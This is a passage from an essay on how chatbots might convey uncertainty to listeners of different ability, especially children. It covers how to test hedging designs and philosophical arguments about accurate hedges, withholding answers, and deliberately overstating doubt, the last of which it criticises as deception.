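The chatbot also needs information about who is asking. U-Lens let readers set their own knowledge of the topic and the amount of detail they wanted, which is more respectful than guessing from their spelling. But a seven-year-old may not be able to do this. If it's unclear who is asking, the child's version is the safest to show first. A confident reader would need to ask one follow-up question, but a child shown the confident reader's version could come away with the words "two hours is long enough".

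### How to test a design

A test has to show whether the listener accepts fewer wrong answers without giving up too many right ones. The following procedure would do that:

1. Recruit the people the design is for. Measure adults' numeracy and reading, and report results by level. Test children in narrow age bands.
2. Use questions that they can't answer unaided but that have known answers. For children, questions about unfamiliar animals are safer than questions about medicine.
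3. Compare four versions: plain answers, a standing warning, the new design placed where the real system would place it, and the same design placed at random. If random placement works equally well, the design has only made people warier.
4. Record separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Also record whether they check and whether the check succeeds.
5. Test again at least a week later, without the system.

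*The Decision to Verify* (2026) analysed right and wrong chatbot answers separately and found that people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Averaging over both could make trust look harmless. Asking people how sure they feel isn't a good substitute for separating the two, because Bo and colleagues found that confidence sometimes rose more after a wrong decision to follow or ignore advice than after a right one.

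Bo and colleagues counted only the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice, so that accepting the advice meant changing one's mind. They then divided the acceptance rate for good advice by the acceptance rate for bad advice. A ratio of 1 means that people can't tell the two apart. The ratio is useful but can mislead by itself. If people accept 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the ratio is 3. If they accept only 20% and 5%, it rises to 4, even though they now reject most of the right answers. Young children may have no first answer to change, in which case researchers can only record whether they accept what they hear.

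Researchers should decide before the test how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. The figures for Theta show why. Suppose people responded the same way to a system that is right on 90 of 100 questions.

| | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation and sources | 18.1 | 7.7 |
| Sources only | 23.9 | 6.8 |

Leaving out the explanation makes listeners reject about six right answers for each wrong one it keeps them from accepting. This is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is at least seven times as bad as rejecting a right one, which is unlikely for trivia but quite possible for medicine.

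By a common rule of thumb, a test like this needs about 400 wrong answers for each version to detect a fall in acceptance from 60% to 50%, and more if each person judges several. A chatbot that errs one time in ten would have to give 4,000 answers to make that many mistakes. Researchers can add mistakes, but children who see two wrong answers in a row tend to stop following the speaker, and the test would then measure their response to an obviously bad chatbot. Withholding the right answers until the end of the session would reduce this problem, but every child should hear them before leaving.

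## Is an accurate hedge honest if the listener cannot use it?

The suggested advice for the seven-year-old left out the chatbot's most likely answer, which was yes. A designer could instead give every reader the same accurate sentence, such as "It's probably fine, but there's a 40% chance this is wrong." The seven-year-old might hear only "it's fine", and people can reasonably disagree about whether the speaker would be at fault. On one view, a speaker only has to state the right degree of confidence. On another, the listener must also be able to understand and assess what she hears. On a third, a speaker who can't convey the doubt should withhold the answer or send the listener to someone who can judge it.

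### Stating the right degree of confidence

Philosophers who write about hedges have mostly asked what the speaker commits to. Benton and van Elswyk (2020), in *Hedged Assertion*, argue that a plain statement represents the speaker as knowing something, and that a hedge conveys that the speaker doesn't know it. Part of their evidence is how certain sentences sound. "Jane left the party, perhaps, but I don't know" sounds fine. Replacing "but I don't know" with "indeed, I know this" makes it sound strange, because nobody needs to hedge what they know. The unhedged "Jane left the party but I don't know that she did" sounds almost contradictory, although both halves could be true.

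In *Hedged testimony*, Van Elswyk proposes that speakers must be in the position their words signal, whether or not they hedge. Someone who says flatly that a shop is open must know it, and someone who says "I think it's open" must think so. Speakers break the rule if they sound surer than they are. Hedging also changes what a listener can demand. A listener can fairly ask "How do you know?" after a plain statement, but someone who said "probably" only has to explain why it is probable.

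A chatbot that is right 60% of the time on questions like the girl's follows this rule when it says "probably". If a speaker has no further duty, then a girl who hears "probably" as "yes" has misread the answer, and the remedy is to teach her what hedges mean.

Yona and colleagues defend this view on practical grounds. They point out that people trust doctors who reliably separate diagnoses from hypotheses, even though no doctor knows everything. They would therefore use the word "hallucination" only for *confident* errors. A wrong answer with a fitting hedge would count as a hypothesis for the user to consider.

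But they add that this depends on users being able to interpret the uncertainty, and van Elswyk likewise assumes that the listener understands. Neither argues that an accurate hedge is enough for someone who doesn't. If the girl misses the hedge, a wrong answer is as dangerous to her as one stated confidently, even if the hedge accurately expressed the chatbot's uncertainty.

Education could help, but it may be too slow for the girl with the cough, who needs an answer tonight. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about bad news lowers trust in science because people think science is infallible, and that the solution is to correct this belief through education, not to lie. Lessons might correct a similar misconception in children who expect devices to know every fact, but a five-year-old may still be years away from giving a speaker credit for justified hesitation.

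### Being understood

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation depends on cooperation. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs, avoid claims for which they lack evidence, and be clear. Whether a statement is clear and informative enough depends on the listener. "Turn left where the bakery used to be" is accurate, but it doesn't help a visitor who doesn't know where the bakery was.

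Onora O'Neill's *A Philosopher Looks at Digital Communication* treats three conditions as presuppositions of communication. The audience must be able to get the message (accessibility), understand it (intelligibility) and judge whether to believe it (assessability). A confidence score on a help page that nobody opens fails the first condition. "Exceptionally unlikely" failed the second for the woman who thought it sounded positive. "60% sure" fails the third if nobody can find out how often the chatbot is right when it gives that figure.

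O'Neill also doubts that disclosure alone earns trust. In *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication*, she notes that after fifteen years of transparency requirements in Britain, people apparently trusted many of the institutions concerned less than before, though she leaves the cause open. In her essay *A Point of View*, she argues that people place trust well in everyday life because they know, or can find out, enough to check and challenge what others tell them. The girl with the cough can't check or challenge a claim about medicine in this way.

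Whether a speaker is honest seems to depend more on what misunderstandings they could have foreseen than on whether anyone misunderstood them, since no speaker can prevent every misunderstanding. The IPCC's Chinese translators may have made an innocent mistake when they chose a word for "unlikely" that many readers took to mean "impossible". Anyone who kept using that word after learning this would be misleading readers, even though the English original was accurate.

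The same standard should apply to chatbots. A company misleads children if its chatbot gives them a hedge that the company knows they will hear as a yes, even if the hedge is accurate and therefore not a lie. Companies could fairly say now that nobody has measured how children respond to a chatbot's hedges, but that excuse is weak for a company that offers its chatbot to children, because it could run the test itself.

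### Withholding the answer

Van Elswyk's explanation of why hedges exist can also be used to argue for withholding answers, although he doesn't use it that way. Without hedges, speakers who didn't know something would have to stay silent or deceive their listeners by sounding as if they knew. Hedges let them share the information they have and warn listeners about the risk of relying on it. If the listener can't use the warning, the speaker must again choose between silence and deception, and silence may be better.

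However, a system that stays silent when unsure can also withhold many right answers, because its confidence doesn't fully separate them from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and whose confidence has a discrimination score of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, it would have to discard 52% of its right answers, or 39 of the 75 in every 100. With a score of 0.85, the top of the range they found for real models, it would still lose about 28% of its right answers. The loss falls below 5% only at scores of 0.95 or more.

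If chatbots withhold answers mainly from people who struggle with hedges, they will give the least information to those who already have the least. People with nobody else to ask will lose the most. A parent who knows a nurse can do without a chatbot's answer about cough syrup. But millions of young Americans have asked a chatbot for mental health advice and told nobody, and for some of them "talk to an adult" may be no answer.

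Speakers can also be wrong about what listeners can cope with. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, cites a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer said they would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. Patients who never learned of the diagnosis could hardly object to not being told. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) adds that trust erodes when people suspect someone is withholding information "for their own good".

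Sending the listener to someone else is usually better than silence. Moore points out that laypeople seldom judge experts on their own, and instead rely on what he calls trust proxies, such as a parliamentary inquiry, a newspaper, or the activist group ACT UP, which scrutinised AIDS research on behalf of people affected by the disease. A proxy needs to know enough to tell good practice from bad, but doesn't have to be an expert. A parent who can read the label could act as the girl's proxy.

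Accurate confidence figures are also worth publishing when most users can't interpret them, because proxies can use them on users' behalf. A children's charity or an independent tester could compare a chatbot's stated confidence with its record and tell parents whether to rely on it. As Moore admits, this only shifts the problem of judging experts, because parents would still have to decide which proxies to trust.

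### Overstating doubt on purpose

Suppose a certain kind of answer from a system has a 30% chance of being wrong, and listeners halve whatever doubt they hear. If the system accurately reports a 30% chance of error, they will believe the chance is 15%. If it falsely reports 60%, they will believe the correct figure of 30%.

The philosopher Stephen John defends a similar view in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), where he argues that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. He argues this partly because the public often has a false picture of how science works, so accurate information can lead people to reject well-supported claims. When climate scientists' emails became public in 2009, for example, many outsiders saw signs of underhanded behavior in what Moore describes as fairly ordinary conduct.

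Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, describes how John applies this to uncertainty. John accepts honesty as the default, but thinks institutions should aim to get people to accept claims that it is in their interest to believe. If honest hedging would fail, a falsely precise claim might "well-lead" them, the opposite of misleading them. In his example, one wolf is attacking the sheep, but the shepherd cries that it is a pack. The townsfolk correctly believe that the sheep are in danger, and save the flock.

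John's climate example involves hiding doubt and the imagined chatbot exaggerates it, but in both cases a false statement produces a true belief. A defender of the chatbot could add that it is only translating. If listeners take "60%" to mean 30%, then "60%" is how to tell them 30%, and Grice's advice to consider the hearer seems to support this.

Some adjustments really are translation. A chatbot that avoids "possible" because people read it in two different ways isn't deceiving anyone. Moore's main objection to John, that well-leading can't work if the speaker tells the audience about it, helps to distinguish translation from deception. A company could announce that it chooses its probability words by testing how readers interpret them, and the words would work as well as before. If it announced that it doubles its percentages because readers don't take them seriously, readers would have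 good reason to stop halving them, and they would then believe 60%. The doubling depends on secrecy, which is a good reason to call it deception.

A seven-year-old wouldn't read the announcement, so the doubling might still work on her. But her parents could read it, and they might well object to a device that gives their daughter false numbers.

Van Elswyk's rule treats words and numbers differently when speakers understate their confidence. It forbids them to sound surer than they are, but it doesn't always forbid them to sound less sure. Someone who knows that the shop is open also thinks so, and may say "I think it's open". Similarly, a system that is 70% confident in its answer can truthfully say that the answer is "possibly" right. This can still mislead listeners, because they tend to assume that a speaker who could have said something stronger would have done so. It also gives them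 less reason to believe the answer than the system could have given. But if the system said "There's a 60% chance that this is wrong", that would be false, because it puts the chance at 30%.

Figdor objects to John's position on grounds of respect. John himself rules out "wishful speaking", which is communicating claims that are not well established for ends other than knowledge, such as profit or policy. He says it treats the audience's beliefs as mere means. Figdor argues that the shepherd does the same to the townsfolk, even if he also gives them a true belief. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position, calling it a form of paternalism. These replies are persuasive for adults. They need an extra step for children, because most people think adults may decide some things for a seven-year-old. But an adult can decide for her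 whether she can have more syrup without telling her anything false.

Doubling also fails in practice for answers that are more likely wrong than right, since a system can't state a 120% chance of error. The most doubtful answers would all get the same label, so listeners couldn't tell a 50% risk from a 90% one. Companies also have their own reasons to exaggerate doubt, because a speaker who hedges takes on less responsibility. Van Elswyk notes that it is very hard to catch someone who hedges strategically. If companies were allowed to overstate doubt for the listener's good, they could use the same excuse when they were only protecting themselves. That would probably violate John's standard, but outsiders would struggle to detect it.

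The seven-year-old's version of the advice avoids most of this trouble. "This computer doesn't know if more is safe for you" is true of a system with a 60% chance of being right, because 60% falls far short of knowledge. The sentence withholds the most likely answer, but it doesn't give her a false figure. Designers are tempted to overstate doubt mainly when they insist on giving the answer and rely on the hedge to make it safe.

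### One sentence, two readers

Overstating doubt also harms people who take the words at face value. The table shows what two readers would believe about an answer that has a 30% chance of being wrong.

| Stated chance of error | Reader who takes it literally | Reader who halves it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 30% | 15% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 60% | 60% | 30% |

No single number gives both readers the right belief. How much this matters depends on what they do next. Suppose they check any answer they think has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If the system reports a 30% chance of error, only the literal reader checks. If it reports 60%, both do, and the exaggeration does little harm.

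Now suppose the readers can't check an answer, and act on it unless they think it is more likely wrong than right. If the stated chance of error is 30%, both readers act on the answer. If it is 60%, the literal reader, who understood the system perfectly, is misled into rejecting every such answer, giving up 70 right ones in every 100 to avoid 30 wrong ones.

The two readers may also have different things at stake. Some philosophers argue that how much evidence scientists need before making a claim depends on how bad a mistake would be. In *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, John argues that this reasoning doesn't apply to public communication. Someone advising a friend can consider how a mistake would affect that friend, but a public statement reaches people who value different things. In *Epistemic risk paternalism*, John (2019) uses the term "epistemic risk misalignment"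 for cases in which scientists decide how much evidence is enough based on values their audiences don't share.

A company that exaggerates doubt to be on the safe side decides for everyone that rejecting a right answer matters less than accepting a wrong one. A reader who disagrees can't correct for this without knowing the original figure. An accurate percentage lets readers weigh the stakes themselves, but only if they can use percentages.

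Unlike a public report, a chatbot can word its answer for one person. But families share devices and people forward screenshots, so the versions shouldn't contradict one another. A mother can read that 4 in 10 answers like this are wrong while her daughter reads that "the computer doesn't know", and the two messages are compatible. But if one version gives 30% and the other 60%, they will have reason to doubt both.

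### What facts can settle

If every listener could use a hedge, all three views would usually recommend the same accurate sentence, so much of the disagreement depends on how well listeners understand hedges. Experiments could show how many seven-year-olds take "probably fine" to mean yes, and whether lessons change that. If a few lessons could teach children to understand hedges, the case for withholding answers would be much weaker. It would also be weaker if children who got no answer asked a less careful chatbot, and stronger if most of them asked a parent.

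Experiments cannot settle other disagreements. John and Figdor could agree about everything the townsfolk believed and did, and still disagree about whether the shepherd wronged them. Researchers can measure how many right answers a cautious design loses for each wrong one it prevents, but they cannot measure how many are worth losing, or whether careful readers should give up some right answers to protect other readers. A child's age raises both kinds of question. Psychologists can measure how well a nine-year-old understands a risk, but someone still has to decide how well she must understand it before a chatbot may leave the choice to her.
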